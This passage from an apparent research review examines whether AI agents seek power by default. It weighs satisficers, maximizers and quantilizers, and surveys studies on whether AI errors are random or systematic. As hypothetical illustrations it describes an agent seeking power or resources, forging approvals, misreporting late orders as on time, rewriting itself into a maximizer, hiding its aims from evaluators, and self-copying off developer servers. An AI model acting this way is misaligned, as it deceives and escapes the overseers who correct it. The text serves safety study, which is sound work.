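In the 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting outcomes. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contained sixteen outcomes and staying on still led to four, the inbox agent with random goals would enter Dreamland 80% of the time. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then the number of outcomes wouldn't predict what the agent will do.

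The second reply is more convincing. An agent that cares about deliveries has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown, since neither gets any food to the hospital. This reply keeps the original argument for survival without the counting, but it works only for agents whose goals concern the outside world.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the two numbers swapped, the person would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favor crime without making crime any more likely. Developers don't draw an agent's goals at random, and Thorstad argues that they may be able to give it enough moral understanding to reject disempowering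 people.

Thorstad illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When told to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the model refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up research. This is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by such an instruction, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would act during a long task, because the model was only answering a question about a hypothetical case.

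The best reply to the objection about random goals is to draw from a narrower set of goals. Developers choose the training tasks, but several motives could produce the same good behavior on them, and developers may not control which one the agent ends up with. It is more reasonable to treat the agent's goal as a random draw from those motives than from all possible goals. But nobody knows what share of those motives would favor taking power, so this reply makes the danger plausible without showing that it is likely.

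*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partially defends instrumental convergence against Thorstad and Gallow. In Tarsney's model, the agent maximizes expected utility and we know nothing about its final goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence has "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, we can't say whether a larger budget or the password to the finance system would give the inbox agent more power until we know its objective. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. A maximizer that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal.

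Satisficing weakens even this part of the defense. Absolute power would meet any threshold that can be met, but many lesser means would also meet an easy one. An agent that needs nine orders delivered by eleven o'clock can meet its threshold by booking a truck. Satisficing therefore supports Thorstad's objection about the degree of power, as long as the threshold is easy to meet.

### How to write down "enough"

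Designers can define "enough" in ways that leave the agent nearly as dangerous as before. Suppose the food company wants its nine stranded orders delivered, and programs the agent to maximize the chance that all nine arrive. This agent is still a maximizer, though its score has an upper limit. It gains nothing from a tenth delivery, but it can always try to raise the chance of delivering the nine from 99% to 99.9% by booking spare trucks, checking on the drivers repeatedly, or locking out anyone who might cancel a booking.

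The company could instead program the agent to accept any plan with an expected total of at least nine deliveries. It would then accept a plan with a 90% chance of ten deliveries. But it would also accept a plan with a 1% chance of 900 deliveries and a 99% chance of none, because 0.01 × 900 is also 9. If a reckless attempt to take over a competitor's business had those odds, the agent would accept it, just as it would accept booking a truck. The threshold rules out plans that score too low, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining plans the agent chooses.

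### Reasons to become or build a maximizer

One of those remaining plans may be to become a maximizer, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so if a satisficer has found a plan that would meet its target, a maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well. If that plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to meet the target.

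A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by turning itself into a maximizer. The satisficer is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but it can refuse and get 10 instead. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which isn't enough. A maximizer would refuse and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the satisficer has to become one before the toss.

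The example assumes that the agent can't commit to refusing the 9. If it could choose a complete plan in advance, it would meet its target without rewriting itself, although in this case it would behave exactly like a maximizer.

Armstrong's argument is also much weaker if the agent expects to meet its target anyway. Becoming a maximizer would still be acceptable to it, but so would staying as it is. Armstrong mentions another exception for cases where other agents might penalize maximizers. If the food company checked the agent's code every night and shut down any version it didn't recognize, the agent would put the deliveries at risk by rewriting itself.

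Overload creates a further exception, because Armstrong compares the decisions that the two kinds of agent make but not the time they need to make them. On Monday morning, a maximizer that compared all sixty carriers might miss the eleven o'clock deadline that the satisficer met by choosing the fourth. A maximizer that accounted for the value of its own time would avoid this, but the satisficer would then have to build a more sophisticated successor.

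An agent that can't change itself may still be able to build another program. The inbox agent could write one that minimizes late deliveries and connect it to the payment system. Another reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that such a program might keep going after the satisficer had met its goal. Overload gives an agent more reason to delegate in this way, because it has 140 unread messages to deal with and "as few late orders as possible" is easier to write than a careful description of when to stop.

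Armstrong's later *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes agents for which the argument fails. A satisficer can adopt a maximizer's plan because it accepts any score above its threshold. An agent whose goal is an expected score between 4 and 6 usually can't, because the maximizer's plan would push the expected score above 6.

Such an agent can even benefit from the circular choices that money pumps exploit. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and chance will remove one of them, with equal probability, before the agent chooses. If the agent commits in advance to picking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, its expected score is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within its target range. Any fixed ranking gives an expected score outside that range.

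This design still allows extreme plans. An agent aiming for an expected score of about 5 could toss a coin, carry out a ruthless plan worth 10 on heads, and do nothing on tails. Its expected score would be 5, even though it would carry out the ruthless plan half the time.

### Sampling from ordinary actions

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how unusual an agent's behavior can be. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action. For the inbox agent, the source could be a careful human dispatcher. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of them at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

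This puts a limit on the harm. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer drops actions that made up 99% of the dispatcher's behavior. To bring the total back to 100%, it makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely, and so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the expected harm of the trusted source

Suppose careful dispatchers forge an approval in one decision out of a million. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer does so in at most one out of 10,000, even if all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring ones. This limit doesn't require a list of harmful actions, but it does require a trusted source that almost never takes them. It can also be too weak for a very large harm. If a disaster has a one in a million chance under the trusted source, the quantilizer could raise that to one in 10,000, which may be unacceptable, especially for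 an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

The limit also depends on applying the procedure to whole plans. Suppose that forging an approval takes three steps, and that a dispatcher takes each with probability 1 in 1,000, given the steps before it. The dispatcher then completes the forgery with probability 1 in 1 billion. A quantilizer that chose among whole plans would raise this to at most 1 in 10 million. If it chose each step separately, it could raise the probability of each step to 1 in 10, and that of the whole forgery to 1 in 1,000.

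Quantilizing protects by starting from ordinary behavior, so it doesn't help if the base distribution is uniform over all possible outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli show that such quantilizers have the same tendency as maximizers, and the inbox agent in the symmetric case would again stay on 80% of the time.

A similar limit applies to a busy agent. Suppose it draws k options from its trained habits and takes the best one. It can only choose an option it drew, so any given option is at most k times as likely as it would be under habit alone. An agent that has time to consider sixty options can make a rare harmful action up to sixty times as likely, but only up to four times as likely if overload limits it to four options. Overload therefore weakens optimization pressure, but this is reassuring only if the habits are safe to begin with and the agent doesn't invent new options when it lacks good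 ones.

### Keeping an agent satisfied

Developers could also try to satisfy an agent whose goals they got wrong. A 2026 proposal applies this idea to unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores from whatever grades the agent's work. Developers would find out what the agent wants and provide nearly all of it after each task, unless they caught the agent undermining their control. They might add a small bonus for good work. The proposal compares such preferences to hunger, which most people can satisfy without harming anyone, but which might lead many to steal if they had no other way to eat.

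If an agent can get nearly everything it wants by cooperating, a takeover attempt has to be very likely to succeed before it's worth trying. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating. If the agent fully trusts them, it gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 99%. If it thinks they have only a 60% chance of keeping the promise, that threshold falls to about 59%. An agent that expected only 0.2 from honest work would try if the chance of success were above 20%.

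Overload makes honest work less rewarding for an agent whose score depends on results. The inbox agent is furthest below its aspiration level on the Monday when everything is late, and it has the most reason then to mark late orders as on time. Giving it nearly the full score for honest work, even when the trucks are late, would remove most of that incentive.

Finding out what the agent wants may be difficult. In two small trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could choose its payment for a short history task, either a charity donation or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. Both times it said it didn't have preferences of this kind. It chose the donation in one trial and turned down both options in the other.

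A satisfied agent may also become lazy or pursue something worse. Suppose an agent's motives are 90% a wish for high scores and 10% a wish for lasting power. Once the scores are guaranteed, the wish for power may determine most of its behavior, although it still wouldn't want to get caught and lose its scores. The proposal therefore makes most sense for agents without such ambitions. It also isn't meant to work once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

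### Satisficers by design and maximizers without time

An agent designed to settle for enough (a satisficer) and a busy maximizer can both book the fourth carrier on Monday and move on to the cold store. In a quiet week, the satisficer would still stop at the fourth carrier, but the maximizer could renegotiate every carrier's contract and think about how to get a larger budget.

An agent may need only one quiet hour to plan something it has been putting off. If each working day has a 1% chance of including such an hour, the chance of at least one in a year of 250 working days is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Overload that lifts occasionally therefore delays a patient maximizer but doesn't stop it.

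A maximizer also has a reason to reduce its own load. In the earlier model of limited attention, an agent choosing between two actions picked the better one 56% of the time when information was very hard to process and 98% of the time when it was easy. If each of Monday's 140 messages requires a choice like this, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the agent would get about 59 more of them right with easy information than with very hard information. That would be useful for almost any objective. More computing power, helper programs and authority to ignore some of the staff would all make attention less scarce, so overload can itself become a reason to seek power.

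A designed satisficer that is failing to meet its target has the same reason to seek more resources, but it should stop once it can meet the target. If the company wants 95% of orders on time and one helper program is enough to achieve that, the agent won't seek a second. A maximizer would seek another as long as the improvement in deliveries was worth more than the helper cost.

Developers could also produce a satisficer by accident. If they train an agent only on overloaded days, it may learn a habit of taking the first acceptable carrier, even when it has plenty of time. Developers could check for this habit by reducing the load, but even a maximizer might not resume its plans if it had forgotten them. To postpone a plan until a quiet week, an agent must retain its objective, either in its trained motives or in its notes.

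## Measurements of whether AI errors are random or systematic

An agent that kept a wrong objective would tend to make mistakes in the same direction every time, so a fixed wrong goal would poorly explain mistakes in different directions. Several research groups have therefore given AI models the same task many times and checked whether the errors repeat.

### A survey about hot messes

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are cleverer than other animals but often undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then sorted them by intelligence,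 and six others sorted them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

The first group had to judge how capable each entity was, regardless of how well it used its abilities. The second group got one question phrased three ways: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fit a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess".

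One group of raters ranked living creatures, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entities ranked as more intelligent were mostly ranked as less coherent. But the raters were a few scientists who knew Sohl-Dickstein, and although they largely agreed about intelligence, they disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have seen less purpose in behavior that they found hard to follow. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic, because we understand fewer of the reasons for its behavior.

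In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that coherence in the raters' sense is unrelated to the power to do harm. One commenter thought Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable now. The same commenter added that a community of orcas would be much safer next to a nematode than next to a human, even if the nematode is the more coherent of the two.

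Sohl-Dickstein had allowed that an entity could become more effective even as a smaller fraction of its capability served a consistent purpose. Its effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by that fraction. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 50% to 20%, effectiveness still rises from 5 to 20.

### Splitting an error into two parts

Hägele and colleagues, who included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with measurements. They used an old result from statistics:

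error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

Suppose the cold store needs 10 pallets of milk, and we ask an agent four times how many to order.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
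|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two agents have the same average squared error, 4. The first always orders two pallets too many, as an agent with a wrong target would. The second is wrong every day, but its errors average to zero. The third has a wrong target and is also a little erratic.

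To score a model on a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. The score depends only on the mix of random and systematic error, so a model can make far fewer mistakes than another and still have a higher score.

### The models and the tasks

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3. All of them are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The experiments date from the summer of 2025, so these models are well behind current ones.

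There were four main kinds of task:

- GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in science.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The study used 5,700 of them.
- SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real faults in software. Here each answer was a record of which automatic tests the repaired code passed.
- The safety questions ask a model about such things as whether it would accept being disconnected or having its objectives changed.

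Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of worked examples before the question and collected three answers with each set. The variance on those tests therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

The answers to the multiple-choice questions were letters, which can't be averaged like numbers. Hägele and colleagues therefore treated each answer as a set of probabilities, one for each option, and used a version of the same formula for probabilities.

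### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it was also higher on tasks where the agent took more actions. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the relationship between reasoning length and error-incoherence was almost identical at every model size, even though the larger models got more questions right.

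Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

That comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Many questions may have only one option that looks right after a short argument but several that look right after a long one. Any reasoner who thought at length about such a question would spread their answers over more options. The wider spread would then reflect the questions much more than the models.

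Raising a model's official reasoning budget had a different effect from letting it reason longer on its own. With a larger budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra budget gives a model more chances to notice its mistakes and backtrack. More thinking therefore doesn't always make errors more random.

### Bigger models and harder questions

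The hot mess theory predicts that larger models will be less coherent, but the results were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models increased in size to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up more of the remaining error.

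They repeated the test on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma but not for Llama. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

RobertM complains that the paper's summary emphasized the few results that favored the theory. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Even for Gemma on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. David Johnston, who defended the study in the comments, thought it fairer to say there was no clear relationship between size and coherence.

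### A model trained to walk downhill

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer's task was to find the lowest point of a valley-shaped function in four dimensions, which curved 50 times more sharply in some directions than in others. An ordinary program moved downhill from 20,000 starting points, taking thousands of small steps each time. The models learned to predict the program's next step from its current position.

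The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from new starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom. As the models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance, so variance made up most of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

"Variance" means something slightly different here. Each model always took the step to which it assigned the highest probability, so it would have repeated the same path from the same starting point, and the variance comes from using different starting points. It measures how well the model reaches one target from many positions, which is closer to the steady pursuit in the takeover argument than anything in the multiple-choice tests.

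RobertM doubts that the result is evidence about misaligned AI, because the small models missed the bottom only because they couldn't follow the path. This is a good reason not to treat their bias as a wrong goal. But the experiment shows that a system can have the right target, get better as it grows, and still drift on long tasks. The largest of these models was thousands of times smaller than the largest Qwen3 in the study, so it is unclear whether the same order of learning holds for an agent that manages an inbox.

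### Averaging the errors away

If errors are random, they cancel when we average enough answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same. With E answers in each group,

error-incoherence = (variance/E) / (bias² + variance/E)

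Suppose a model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4. A single answer has an error of 5 and an error-incoherence of 0.8. Averaging groups of four answers reduces the error to 2 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. With groups of 32, the error is 1.125 and the error-incoherence is 0.11, so nearly all the remaining error is systematic.

A company can combine repeated attempts only before its agent acts. It could have the inbox agent draw up a delivery plan eight times and combine the results, but it can't average the destinations of trucks it has already sent. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions that can't be undone, but they expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance too. Random error is therefore a weak safeguard against a system with a wrong goal, because anyone who wants the system to work better has a reason to remove that error.

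How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error is random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.5 million answers. They found that a model's answers to the same question were wrong in much the same way each time. In the median model, this shared error made up 91% of the variation in error, so error-incoherence could be at most about 9%.

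Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Three rounds of debate between copies of the same model cut their disagreement by 93% but did not remove the error they shared.

These models were fairly small, and they estimated numbers instead of choosing from a list. But the contrast with o4-mini suggests that whether AI errors are mostly random or mostly systematic depends heavily on the task.

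### A nearly perfect model can get the worst score

Error-incoherence describes the errors a model makes, however few there are. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is almost always right, but its error-incoherence is nearly 1, the same as for an agent that never gets the number of pallets right. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

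Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined how this affects the multiple-choice results. They invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the study's own code:

| How the nine answers split | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
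| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a worse score than one that answers evenly at random. The reason is that the code's "average" answer is almost exactly the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is zero and any error at all counts as variance. For most sets of answers, the score is close to

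share of answers that differ from the most common one / share of answers that are wrong

In the last row, one answer in nine differs from the most common one and eight in nine are wrong, so the score is (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125. The study also measured error by squared distance, but this doesn't remove the problem, since the model in the first row would score 0.89 on that measure.

Adding up many questions doesn't remove it either. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions ten times each. On five of them it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the other five it is right eight times out of ten. It makes 60 mistakes, 10 of which depart from its usual answer to the question, so it scores 10/60, or about 0.17. A stronger model is always right on the first five questions and right nine times out of ten on the rest. It makes 5 mistakes, which all depart from its usual answer, so it scores 1.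 The stronger model departs from its usual answer half as often, but its score is six times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, to the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. They also fell on GPQA. This undermines the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions. It doesn't directly affect the finding about reasoning length, which also held on SWE-bench and with models that stated a probability for each option.

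### Scattered errors and steady goals

Even a perfect measure of error-incoherence would not show whether an agent has a steady goal. An agent with circular preferences that made the same bad series of swaps every day would have an error-incoherence of zero.

Randomness can also be the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Someone who compared the player's moves across many games might conclude that it didn't know how to play.

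The tests were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far a model falls short of its training objective, and how far that objective differs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because a correct answer or a passed test was what they wanted. The inbox agent that tries to avoid the mark "late" would fail because of the second part. Its errors would be systematic, and the researchers worry that this kind of error could come to dominate as models improve.

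A model that hid its aims could also get a reassuring score. It would answer the test questions as well as it could, and its few mistakes would be accidental. RobertM argues that such a model would look "incoherent" but friendly as long as anyone was measuring it.

Johnston replied that the study still provides some evidence about goals. A very capable model with the wrong goal can usually identify which action serves that goal, so its failures should repeat. A model whose goal changed at random each time would struggle with long tasks, because the goal might change again halfway through. So if capable models mostly fail in scattered ways, they are less likely to combine great skill with a wrong goal. But Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would call this evidence "extremely weak". That seems right, especially because the errors on these tests were mainly errors of knowledge and reasoning.

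### How the researchers revised the study

One of the researchers replied to RobertM and agreed with some of the criticism. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, particularly for superintelligence.

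The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls its measure "error-incoherence". In the abstract of the ICLR conference version, Hägele and colleagues wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised abstract, they make this claim about the models' failures instead. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and the effect of longer reasoning and action as their most robust finding. They still take the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

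The study varied the length and difficulty of tasks. It did not interrupt the models, add irrelevant messages or give them several jobs at once, so it did not test overload. Long tasks may have some of the same effects as overload, since both give an agent more opportunities to lose track, but only tests that add interruptions and clutter directly can show whether these make an agent's errors more random.

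### Later measurements on newer models

Several later studies, some of them on models from 2026, measure something close to error-incoherence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 191 tasks. Some tasks involved web research, and others involved helping airline customers. The paper's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

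Consistency was low across all the models and had improved little despite two years of progress. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and therefore vary more. From run to run, agents chose similar kinds of action but in a different order. These results give the hot mess theory some support on newer models, but for some models consistency rose as tasks got harder.

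Coding agents fail both randomly and systematically. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analyzes repeated attempts by two older Llama models to fix 522 software faults. The difficulty of the fault accounted for 53% of the variation in success, and differences between runs of the same model on the same fault accounted for 42%. The paper also examines seven more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that had each attempted the same 500 faults once. Of their 994 failures, 45% were on faults that none of the seven fixed, and retrying would probably not have helped much with those.

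Agents can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Overall, agents were right 82 to 87% of the time on tasks where they followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65% of the time where they followed four or more. This relationship between consistency and accuracy reversed on hard tasks. Models behaved consistently in 61 combinations of a model and a hard task, and the scoring marked 52 of these wrong. In about 70% of those 52, the agent had actually committed to a wrong answer.

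Reasoning itself may make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. On a set of mathematics problems, the rate was above 0.45 for every reasoning model and below 0.45 for every model without reasoning. One model with 32 billion parameters had a rate of 0.30 with its reasoning switched off. The Hot Mess result, which this appears to contradict, comes from a different comparison, between long and short reasoning by the same model. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately allowed more reasoning in that study, errors also usually became slightly less scattered.

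Graham and colleagues instead looked for outright contradictions. They argue that a coherent model can reasonably vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. This could explain the most striking example in the Hot Mess paper, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions on matters where a model should have a definite view. One was what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control.

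In one study, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Sonnet 4 and the much newer Claude Fable 5, answered each question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into positions, treating two answers as different positions if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The 16 models averaged 1.06 positions per question and gave compatible answers in all 20 attempts on between 71% and 94% of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

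The questions favored ordinary models, since developers train them to give settled answers on many of these subjects. The test also asked for single answers rather than work on a long task. An agent that consistently says it would never copy itself might still lose track of that commitment partway through a morning with 140 messages.

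## Experiments that interrupt AI agents or crowd their choices

Several research groups have tested how agents handle overload by interrupting them in the middle of a task, giving them too many options, or burying a task under a long record of unrelated work. Answers to single questions can't show this behavior. If overload makes agents settle for good enough, they should stop sooner and accept less. Some agents did take the first offer they got, but many others kept working long after it had stopped helping.

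### Messages that change the task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test of 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. In each task, the first request is faulty, and a later message corrects it by adding a missing requirement, revising a wrong detail or retracting an unnecessary condition. Zou and colleagues first let the agent work on the faulty request alone. They then replayed that run, sent the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue.

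Agents that managed to use an added requirement usually did so quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 40% to 44% over the same interval, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Three open-weight models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, completed between 23% and 30% within thirty actions.

The table compares each model's runs with and without the added requirement. A run had to satisfy the full request to count as a success, so an agent that never got the message could succeed only by luck or because the missing detail made no difference.

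| Model | Successes without the message | Of those, failures with it | Successes only with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 4 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 5 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 5 | 27 |

Adding a requirement turned 20 of the 105 successes (19%) into failures, with one to five cases per model. The share was similar for revisions (5 of 27) and retractions (45 of 203), even though a retraction only removes a condition. So the content of the message probably wasn't the main cause. Some of the failures may be due to the interruption itself, and some to chance, because agents often fail at a task they completed on an earlier run.

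In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to a university when the user asked it to start from a place called Randyland instead. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, then reported times for the wrong route.

These interruptions carry information the agent needs, so InterruptBench measures how well agents adapt to a changed goal, not how much distraction harms them. In a version with up to three messages per task, Opus completed 5% of tasks with no message and 42% with all three, because the messages supplied information it needed. The inbox agent likewise benefits when the hospital corrects its order, but InterruptBench includes nothing like the other 139 messages in that agent's inbox.

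Opus succeeded 57% of the time when an added requirement came four-fifths of the way through a run and 47% when it came after one-fifth, while Sonnet succeeded 42% of the time with the late requirement and 47% with the early one. A late message leaves more work to reuse but also more to undo, and Opus seems to have been better at judging which work to keep.

### Taking the first offer

The closest test of satisficing comes from Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, who built a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell for restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The score for a purchase is

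utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of what the customer wants. If the dish usually costs $11, then buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant scores 22 − 10 = 12, and buying it for $10 at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −10.

Bansal and colleagues told the shopping agents to maximize this score. But in a test of how the order of offers affected their choices, the agents took the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. The researchers conclude that the agents were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer".

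That description fits what the agents did, but two other explanations are possible. The businesses in the proposal test may have been identical, as all three were in a related test of whether agents favor businesses at the top of a list. Waiting would then have gained nothing, and a maximizer would also have taken the first offer. The agents may also have been willing to accept almost any first offer. A satisficer rejects offers below its aspiration level, so the test would need some bad first offers to show that the agents had such a level.

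A second experiment did expose agents to bad offers by giving them more search results. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

Settling for good enough can't easily explain a loss of 65%. Suppose 100 customers each want an $11 dish, and every agent buys a suitable one at that price. The total score is 100 × 11 = 1,100. An agent that stopped at the first suitable offer might pay a dollar or two more than necessary, which would lower its score by 10 or 20%. For the total to fall by 65% at unchanged prices, about 33 of the 100 agents would have to buy an unsuitable meal, each turning a score of +11 into −11, or 65 would have to buy nothing. Either way, those agents would have failed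 to meet the customer's requirements, which a competent satisficer would have used as its threshold.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra search results do harm because of both confusion and poor design. With more results, an agent may start conversations with businesses that don't suit its customer. These conversations fill its context window and make the first proposal more likely to be a bad one, which the agent then accepts. A market that held back all proposals until a deadline might avoid much of the damage. When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored very close to the maximum.

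Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many search results they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business in its results, but this didn't improve its choices.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds the same decline in a simpler setting, where a model picks one answer from a list of candidates. As the list grew, the model chose worse and unfairly favored early options. Trouble finding information in a long text did not fully explain this. Models did much better when the researchers split the list into groups and had them compare options in stages. If the inbox agent compared its sixty carriers six at a time and then compared the ten winners, it might find a much better truck without any change to the model. So at least some of this overload depends on the software around the agent, which a company can improve.

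### Choosing by a single cue

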